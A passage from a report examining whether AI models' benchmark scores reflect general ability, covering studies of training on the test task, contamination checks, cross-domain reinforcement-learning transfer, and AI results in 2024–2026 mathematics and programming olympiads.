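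This is good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over between tasks. But the "new" tasks were questions from existing benchmarks, and these are much shorter than most jobs. The method also requires questions hard enough to find a model's limits. If the hardest questions are at level 4 and a model answers every question correctly, the results can't show whether its ability is 4 or 6, so a prediction for a level 5 task would be a guess.

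## Controlled experiments on training for a test

Score tables show little about how developers prepared their models, but researchers can prepare models themselves and measure the effect. Their experiments bear on the "without tuning" part of the claim, since a model can be heavily prepared for a benchmark without being fine-tuned on it.

Contamination is the most direct kind of preparation for a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines a broader kind, "training on the test task", as any use of knowledge about a test during training. For instance, a model might train on 100,000 other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice science exam. A model can also get better at a test through unrelated training, as when logic puzzles improve its algebra. That kind of improvement is good evidence of generality,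 while improvement from contamination is no evidence of it and improvement from training on the test task falls in between.

Preparation for a benchmark can begin in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The developers of the Qwen models mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of sources partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a fast classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keeps only about a tenth of the text. A developer who used this method could truthfully say it had never fine-tuned its model for the benchmark.

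### Equal preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices that might count as training on the test task.

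Newer models often also have more computing power behind them, so the researchers compared old and new models at equal computing power by fitting the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, *r* is the score from guessing, and *ε* is random error. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead for the same amount of pretraining computation. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

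The researchers then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, *θ* was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

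To check this explanation, the researchers tried to reproduce the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when both groups got the same further practice.

Another experiment tested whether newer models led on MMLU because of practice or contamination. Researchers usually score two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The MMLU lead also disappeared when the researchers stopped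 listing the options. A model that had memorised the answers should do well in both formats, so newer models probably led because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because of leaked answers or greater knowledge.

Practice also affected which models looked best. When every model got the same preparation, the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. The Qwen 1.5 family had seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computing power used, but after equal preparation all three followed much the same trend. The gain since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power also shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

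The "emergence" in the paper's title refers to abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, models did no better than guessing until pretraining used about 10²² arithmetic operations. After models trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many. The smaller models apparently had some of the knowledge but could not show it in the required format.

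The newer models' skills were real, and anyone who needed word problems solved was better off with one of them. The equalising step on GSM8K included 600,000 mathematics problems, which probably taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. But the experiment weakens the case that the newer models' 19-point lead reflected a better general ability to learn or reason, because fairly little extra training was enough to close the gap.

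The researchers don't want to ban training for a test. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone do this, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

### Larger and newer versions of the experiment

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, 1,464 times in all, and checked whether different benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties,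 two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

After equal practice, the general component in the score table (the first principal component) explained 86% of the variation in scores. Some of what looks like a separate ability on one benchmark therefore seems to come from unequal preparation, and the general component is clearer once preparation is equal. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so the general component may largely reflect size. Scores after equal practice also measure how good each model becomes after a fixed course of training, which is closer to Chollet's idea of acquiring skills than an ordinary score is.

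Equal fine-tuning requires suitable practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that the same model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the practice set. Wang and Heckel replaced the practice set with reinforcement learning. The model first practises on one problem with a known answer. It then attempts each benchmark question many times, without seeing the correct answer, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often for that question.

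They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that other groups had trained further to reason. In those groups' own papers, these versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The lead nearly vanished once every model had gone through the two steps. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions and kept a consistent advantage.

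Wang and Heckel checked whether training on test questions, even without answers, gives a model an unfair advantage on those questions. They trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. A bigger problem is that the two steps are themselves a form of reasoning training. The result may mean that a little reinforcement learning achieves as much as a lot, at least for a model that already knows plenty of mathematics. Even then, the 27 points would be weak evidence of a new ability.

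*Leaderboard Incentives* uses game theory to analyze the same practice. It proves that current benchmarks create a contest between developers with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever they all do, at least one could gain by changing its strategy. If evaluators tune every model before testing it, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. But evaluators would need the developers' cooperation to tune closed models.

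### Detecting contamination

The standard check for contamination is to search the training data for passages that match the test questions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) note in their review of earlier work that this check misses reworded questions, even those that give away the answer. They also describe leaks through datasets derived from a benchmark and through test scores. A team that submits hundreds of versions of a system to the same test and keeps whatever raises the score gradually fits the system to that test, even if nobody on the team has seen a question.

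Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in its answers. They can write new questions, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent flaws. They can also reword old questions, because a model that has memorised a question should do worse on a paraphrase.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. They asked every question in 24 ways, with changes such as paraphrases, different worked examples and random extra characters. On an easy benchmark that asks whether film reviews are positive, models scored 95% to 97% and gave the same answer in all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If errors were random, a model that is right 96% of the time would get all 24 versions right for only about 38%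 of the reviews. Across all the benchmarks, a model's score explained 92.4% of the variation in its consistency.

The models rarely did well on the original wording but badly on the paraphrases, so there was little sign that they had memorised particular sentences. But rewording can't detect training on the test task. A model that has practised thousands of similar questions should handle a paraphrase easily, as should one trained on paraphrases of the test.

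### Reinforcement learning in one domain

Researchers can measure how far training carries over by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method that Karpathy thinks makes models' abilities uneven.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems involved working out who is lying and who is telling the truth. The table gives the change in percentage points during training.

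| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training improved the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training added only 9 points to the logic score, compared with 77 for logic training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had read plenty of mathematics in pretraining, so any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability. It had presumably read much less about these kinds of logic problems and had to learn them directly.

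Some of the transfer may have an even simpler explanation. Each question on the science test, GPQA, has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at 8% to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the grader could recognise. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still below guessing. The model could have gained those 9 points entirely by learning to finish an answer properly, without getting any better at science.

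*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) gives a clearer case of this. Training a model to produce mathematical counterexamples raised its MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%, but the untrained model had scored so low largely because it didn't follow the required answer format. Imitating worked examples taught it the format and raised its score to 55%, and reinforcement learning added the other 10 points. That 10-point gain is the better estimate of how much mathematical skill carried over.

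Other groups have found similar patterns. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, programming and science benefit from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly need training in their own domain. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a three-billion-weight model trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it did poorly at the games. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) found that a model trained to use programming tools on mathematics problems also did better in physics, biology, business and philosophy. The model seems to have learned when to use a tool, which is useful in any subject.

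Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known negative result in *Breaking Barriers*. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, and six improved outside it. Two models of different sizes from the same family were both trained on programming by the same method, but outside programming one lost 23 points and the other gained 24. The 18 models also differed in their training data, methods and starting points, so the averages can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

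Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on fields that depend more on knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It improved at programming but got worse on questions about law, finance, medicine and similar subjects. The programming copy also got worse on those questions. None of the three copies improved significantly overall outside its own domain.

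They conclude that skills carry over between tasks that require similar reasoning, which agrees with most of the other studies. Their stronger claim, that transfer stayed weak in every variant they tried, is less certain. When they repeated the mathematics training with a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, and the second gain was statistically significant by their own test.

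Losses outside the training domain also depend on the training method. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning lose less on other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions, though their gains outside mathematics are small. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models with strong mathematics scores and found that the improvement in mathematics carried over to other tasks for some models but not others.

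### Training agents

Much commercial work now involves agents, which take many actions in a row, such as searching a website and then placing an order. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models in one of five simulated settings and tested them in all five. The settings were web shopping, answering questions with a search engine, household chores, a grid world, and crafting items in a game.

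The models improved by 15 to 79 points in the setting where they trained and by an average of about 3 points in the others. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard shopping tasks by 60 points, so a general inability to handle new tasks doesn't explain the weak transfer between settings. The larger model's shopping score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after training on search, but fell to 10.3 after training in the grid world. Training on several settings together gave consistently good results across them, which suggests that developers can avoid such losses this way. It also means that good scores in many settings don't have to come from one general skill.

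Results look better when models train in many settings that resemble the eventual test. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on about 2,000 software-generated tasks from a collection covering 1,000 small simulated workplaces. In one, a simulated music service, the agent has to build a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. The training added 7.8 points on one outside test of tool use and 9.8 on another, and scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose slightly.

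*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a much larger open model. Reinforcement learning on software-generated agent tasks substantially improved the model's scores on three outside tests of tool use, while reinforcement learning on programming and search alone did not. Training therefore transferred to new tasks of the same general type, but not from programming and search to other tool use.

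Training a model by imitation can also have broad effects. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, trained a model with 27 billion weights on 2,852 recordings of long computer tasks. It improved on all 12 benchmarks they tested, including AutomationBench, the test of professional work in OpenAI's table. But the recordings came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the smaller model may have learned some of the stronger model's general habits, such as checking results and revising a plan. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes that habits like these explain how agents handle tasks unlike those they trained on, since no collection of training tasks could cover every kind of real work.

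*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from business tasks, points out that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test, an improvement may only show that the agent copied it. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. To avoid both problems, *GDPevo* spreads the relevant rules over five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks.

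### The supply of training environments

In the letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, considers language models much more general than earlier systems but far less general than people. Earlier systems could predict house prices or play chess but not both. Language models are more general because they learned from text on almost every subject. Once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web, he writes, progress became piecemeal. To improve a model in one area of finance or healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data on it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many training environments, or "RL gyms", where it practises a narrow set of tasks over and over. A training environment is a simulated workplace with tools, tasks and an automatic way to check the result.

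Ng's examples of what models do badly, such as using simple websites, are probably out of date. His account of how developers fix such weaknesses is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it gave Astra targeted training for professional work. Laboratories also buy training environments from suppliers, but the details are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the purchased tasks resemble those in a given benchmark.

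This market is consistent with skills carrying over from one kind of work to another. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents become general by training in many different environments instead of on more tasks in one. A laboratory that accepted this argument would buy environments for many kinds of work even if it only wanted to improve its agents at work that none of them covered.

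### Small open models and large closed ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models that are tiny by 2026 standards. The equal-preparation studies used models with up to 70 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the main exception. But the claim that one model can saturate many benchmarks without task-specific tuning is about large closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose training data are secret.

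Small models show little sign that skills transfer better as models get larger, though they might. If training in one domain mainly brings out what a model already learned in pretraining, as Yang and colleagues suggest, a model that has learned more about every subject should benefit more widely. But in the experiment by Xi and colleagues, the average improvement in unfamiliar settings was 3.3 points for the model with three billion weights and 3.4 for the one with seven billion. Hu and colleagues found that larger models' gains grew more inside the training domain than outside it. It would be risky to extrapolate from either result to models that are probably hundreds of times larger.

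Developers of closed models could provide better evidence without revealing their training data. They could fine-tune a copy of a model on a fixed set of practice tasks and publish its scores from before and after. In the original experiment, practice helped the older models much more than the newer ones, so a larger improvement suggests that a model has had less earlier practice. The benchmark would need to leave room for improvement, because a model that already scores 99% can't improve much, however little it has practiced.

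## Contests with new problems: general and specialised systems

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model or inspect its training data, but they can test it on problems written after its training ended. Competitions for people produce new problems every year, and organisers keep them secret until the contest starts, so a model trained before then can't have memorised the answers.

*MathArena* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests models on newly released mathematics competitions. This removes nearly all contamination, though a problem setter may unknowingly reuse an old idea. Developers can still train models on similar problems, because olympiad questions fall into familiar types and decades of past papers are online with solutions. Winning a contest is therefore only moderate evidence of generality.

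Contests provide a demanding human baseline because contestants have trained hard and want to win. The International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, are for school students. University teams compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers for each division.

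Scoring rules strongly affect AI systems' results. In the informatics olympiad, contestants write programs for six problems worth 100 points each, and each problem has subtasks that earn part of the points. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best result on each subtask counts. Suppose a model writes a correct program for some subtask 1% of the time. If 50 of its programs are submitted at random, the chance that at least one solves the subtask is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the model instead writes 10,000 programs, about 100 should be correct, and only one of those has to be among the 50 submitted. Good selection software can therefore raise the score a lot without any change to the model, so "one system" in these contests usually means a model and its software.

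### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI built a specialised system for the 2024 informatics olympiad and compared it with a more general successor in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The engineers started from o1, the company's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They continued this training with an emphasis on hard programming problems and the olympiad's submission format, and called the result o1-ioi. Then they wrote software to choose among its answers, which worked as follows:

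1. Split each problem into its subtasks, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write generators of random test inputs, along with programs that check whether an input is valid. Keep an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it.
3. Run all the candidate programs on these inputs, and group together those that always give the same outputs.
4. Score each group using a learned measure of quality, with penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned the penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.
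5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, beginning with the hardest subtask and taking the best program from the best group. Lower a group's score each time one of its programs is used.

o1-ioi took the 2024 olympiad's problems live, with the same ten hours as the contestants, and scored 213 out of 600. This put it at the 49th percentile. Fifty random picks per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection software added 57 points. When OpenAI lifted the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had often written a good enough program, but the software hadn't found it.

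OpenAI also simulated contests from CodeForces, a website where programmers compete for ratings. All the contests took place after the models' training data ended.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, without programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection software | 2214 | 98th |
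| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra training added 134 points and the software another 407. More than two-thirds of the software's contribution came from simply discarding programs that failed the public tests. o3, which had more reinforcement learning than o1 but none of the hand-made strategies, beat the full specialised system by 510 points. By the usual rating formula, a player with that lead should win about 95% of the time.

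o3 scored 395.64 on the 2024 olympiad problems with the normal 50 submissions per problem. It received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that o3 had spent the longest computing. During training, o3 had developed its own method of checking programs. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program that was almost certainly right, then compared its outputs with those of the fast program meant for submission.

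OpenAI concludes that such learned strategies made the hand-built ones unnecessary. This seems right as practical advice, because a company with o3 had little reason to keep improving o1-ioi. But the comparison is seriously flawed as an experiment on specialisation, because o3 differed from o1-ioi in much more than generality. It had far more training, and the version tested on the olympiad had learned from more recent data than the one with the CodeForces rating. OpenAI also ran o3 after the olympiad, though contamination is unlikely, since the company says that the training data ended before the event and that a search found none of the problems in it. The paper gives no score for o3 with o1-ioi's selection software or with extra training for the olympiad, either of which might have improved its result.

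The result fits o3's wider improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 without a special selection strategy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025

OpenAI tried four major contests in 2025, and its staff described the systems in three of them as general-purpose.

| Contest | OpenAI's result | OpenAI's system | Best humans | Google DeepMind |
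|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical olympiad | 35 of 42 | Experimental reasoning model | 42 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Informatics olympiad | Sixth, against 330 people | Ensemble of general-purpose models | First to fifth | – |
| ICPC World Finals | 12 of 12 | GPT-5 and an experimental model | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| AtCoder finals, heuristic division | Second | Not disclosed | First | – |

OpenAI's experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to three former medallists who graded its proofs for OpenAI. It wrote the proofs in ordinary language in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the company's statements about how the model did this. Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation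 at test time, rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology". Noam Brown wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model".

According to these statements, OpenAI did not build a model only for the olympiad, but the model could still have had a lot of practice in mathematics. Brown also said that work in the preceding months had included collecting high-quality mathematics data and training on it. In an interview with Scientific American, Wei described a "mad dash" to get a model ready for the olympiad. The team apparently used general methods to prepare for a particular contest, which counts as training on similar tasks on the scale of task-specific tuning.

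Brown's account of the method is more relevant to generality than the score is. Brown said the team had found techniques that make models much better at tasks that are hard to verify. A proof several pages long is one such task, because experts need hours to grade it, whereas a program can check the answer to a sum. If so, developers can use reinforcement learning for a much wider range of skills than Karpathy's account of 2025 suggests, though they would still have to choose which skills to train.

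OpenAI then entered the informatics olympiad with an ensemble of models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained no custom model for it. The best model in the ensemble was the unmodified model from the mathematical olympiad. OpenAI used another model and a simple rule to select which programs to submit. It went from the 49th percentile to the 98th in a year while making its software much simpler.

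Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company used "an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models" for the ICPC finals and "did not train any model specifically for the ICPC". GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for each of 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the twelfth on the ninth submission. The models could run code but had no internet access.

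GPT-5, which was publicly available at the time, produced correct answers to 11 problems, as many as the best human team solved. However, another model selected those answers, so it isn't clear that GPT-5 would have scored 11 by itself. The conditions also differed from those for human teams, whose three students share one computer.

The AtCoder result is harder to classify as general or specialised. In the heuristic division, programmers spend hours improving their solution to one open-ended problem that has no perfect answer. The programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, finished about 9.5% ahead of OpenAI's model, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). That article calls OpenAI's entry a "custom AI model", but The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* says OpenAI didn't reveal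 which model it was. OpenAI also sponsored the event.

Google DeepMind also moved from specialised systems to a general-purpose model. The Express Tribune reports that the company's 2024 entry in the mathematical olympiad used systems specialised for mathematics and reached a silver medal score. In 2025 it entered a version of Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model, and the olympiad's own graders gave it 35 points. Google disclosed that it had trained this version on additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. The two companies both called their models general-purpose and got the same score, but the amount of preparation differed somewhat.

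An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also entered the ICPC finals, where it solved 10 problems. It competed remotely under the organisers' supervision and started ten minutes after the students.

The strongest evidence for generality from that year is that one unmodified model was good enough for a gold medal in both olympiads. Writing a proof and writing a fast program are quite different tasks, but both benefit from long chains of careful reasoning. In the transfer experiments on small models, training in either mathematics or programming often improved performance in the other. Gold medals in both are weaker evidence of ability in, for example, legal work.

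Neither company's system beat the best young mathematicians. A score of 35 was exactly the gold medal threshold, which 67 of the 630 contestants reached. The products on sale in July 2025 did worse than the contest entries, and all the public models tested in *MathArena* scored below 40% on the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the Deep Think result was not very surprising, because earlier models already seemed to have most of the abilities needed for such problems and would need only small improvements to use them.

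The mathematician Terence Tao gave a reason to be careful with all these comparisons. He imagined a team leader who lets six students work on the same problem together, gives them several days, submits only their best answer, and quietly withdraws the team if no answer is good enough. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then reliably win gold. Companies can make similar choices when they enter a model, and a bad result stays unknown unless the company reports it. Tao's point is weaker where organisers supervised the run. It also matters more for comparing models with each other or with students than for judging whether AI can solve the problems at all.

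### NVIDIA's specialised systems

OpenAI and Google disclosed too little to show how much each part of their preparation contributed. The chip company NVIDIA has published much more detail about its own systems.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested how well a model could perform using selection alone, without further training. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the 2025 informatics olympiad problems. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask. Software grouped the programs by behaviour, much as for o1-ioi, and took one from each group. The model then compared these in pairs, and the submissions came from the groups with the most wins.

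This method scored 446.75 points, slightly above the gold medal threshold of 438.3. Random selection from the same 5,000 programs scored 300.10. Selecting the programs with the longest reasoning scored only 277.36, even though OpenAI had used nearly the same rule successfully with o3. Reasoning length was useful only for choosing a program within a group. A selection rule that works for one model can evidently fail for another, so developers can't assume that a reused harness will help a new model.

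In the group's next paper, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues added specialised training. They collected 22,000 problems from programming websites and from 16 families of contests held over two decades, and removed the ones they would use for testing. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general-purpose open model, wrote worked solutions for two NVIDIA models, Nano and Ultra, to imitate. Nano has 30 billion weights but uses only 3 billion at a time, and Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. The researchers then trained Nano further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each fully correct program. The trained versions are called Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

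Finally, the researchers built GenCorrect, software that uses feedback from the olympiad's grader during the contest. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the software submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another. The grader returns a score for each subtask. For the next round, the software gives the model the best scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen to keep what already works and show what is still missing.

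| Stage | Nano, points on the 2025 olympiad | Ultra, points on the 2025 olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After imitating worked solutions | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not used |
| With GenCorrect, 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

Imitation more than doubled the score of the small model, Nano, but added only about 31 points to that of the large one, Ultra. Reinforcement learning then added another 11 points to Nano's score. The pattern resembles the equal-preparation experiments, in which training helped most when a model had apparently had little similar training before. Ultra already had a good deal of knowledge about programming contests. It was also trained on fewer examples than Nano, with one pass through them instead of three, so the comparison probably understates how much long specialised training could improve its score.

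GenCorrect added 177 points to Nano's score and 198 to Ultra's, more than any stage of training did. But training still mattered for Nano, the small model. The original Nano scored 272 when taking the best of 200 attempts on each subtask, less than the trained version scored with one attempt.

Ficek and colleagues also ran general-purpose models from other companies on the same problems without any further training.

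| Model, single attempt | Informatics olympiad 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| Ultra-CC (specialised) | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| Nano-CC (specialised) | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra (original) | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Nano (original) | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |

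GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro beat both specialised models on all three tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote the solutions that the NVIDIA models were trained to imitate, beat both on two. "Untuned" means only that NVIDIA didn't adapt these models, and their own developers may have trained them on thousands of contest problems.

### The 2026 informatics olympiad

Ficek and colleagues developed a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 contest, using the 2025 problems as a rehearsal. Training it to imitate GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its single-attempt score on those problems from 50.7% to 59.4%. Storing the weights less precisely then made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered the score to 52.8%. They accepted the lower score because GenCorrect needs many programs in a short time. In the last of the five rounds, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200, and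 software tested them on generated inputs to find the best ten.

The system worked on the problems during the contest, before the organisers had published them. It had the same time limit, submission limit and ban on internet access as the contestants, and it ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human among nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the best contestant on any of this olympiad's problem sets.

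The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so the only evidence that the team followed the rules is the team's own account. The researchers plan to release the model and the software, which would let others repeat most of the work. They also rightly say that the comparison used equal time limits but not equal resources, since the system had 760 chips and Xu did not.

After the contest, the team ran its standard GenCorrect pipeline on the same problems five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. Most of the special preparation for 2026 therefore added about 14 points at best, which is well within the variation between runs. The lowest run fell just short of Xu's score, so the system's lead over the best human was fairly large on average but not guaranteed.

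These reruns still used a model trained for programming contests, so they compare one specialised system with another. Testing GLM-5.2 with GenCorrect would be more informative, but the paper's main results don't include that test. The model in the live run was weaker on single attempts at the 2025 problems than GLM-5.2 and both DeepSeek models. If GenCorrect helped those models as much as it helped Ultra-CC, an untuned model could have beaten Xu too. That is a guess, because a model must also be good at using the grader's feedback. On the 2025 problems, Ultra-CC trailed Nano-CC by 344 points to 361 after the first round but finished 34 points ahead.

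### General-purpose models in the 2026 contests

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a score for the 2026 informatics olympiad. General-purpose models achieved good results in two other contests that year.

After the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model it sells, on the six problems without tools or a harness. The model wrote four separate proofs for each problem. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct, and human experts then gave full marks to the first proof for each problem, for a score of 42 out of 42. The gold medal threshold was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Anthropic ran and graded the test itself, but it could not have raised the score by selecting the best proofs, since all of them were judged correct.

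Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also reported perfect scores for their systems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu says its answers were graded through the olympiad's official process. Deedy Das, an American investor, informally tried the problems on four more systems and reported 42 points for each. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which make general-purpose models, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics.

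With so many perfect scores, this olympiad can no longer show whether a mathematical specialist is better than a general-purpose model, but it can still distinguish between cheaper models. Cline, a maker of programming tools, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, at about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5.

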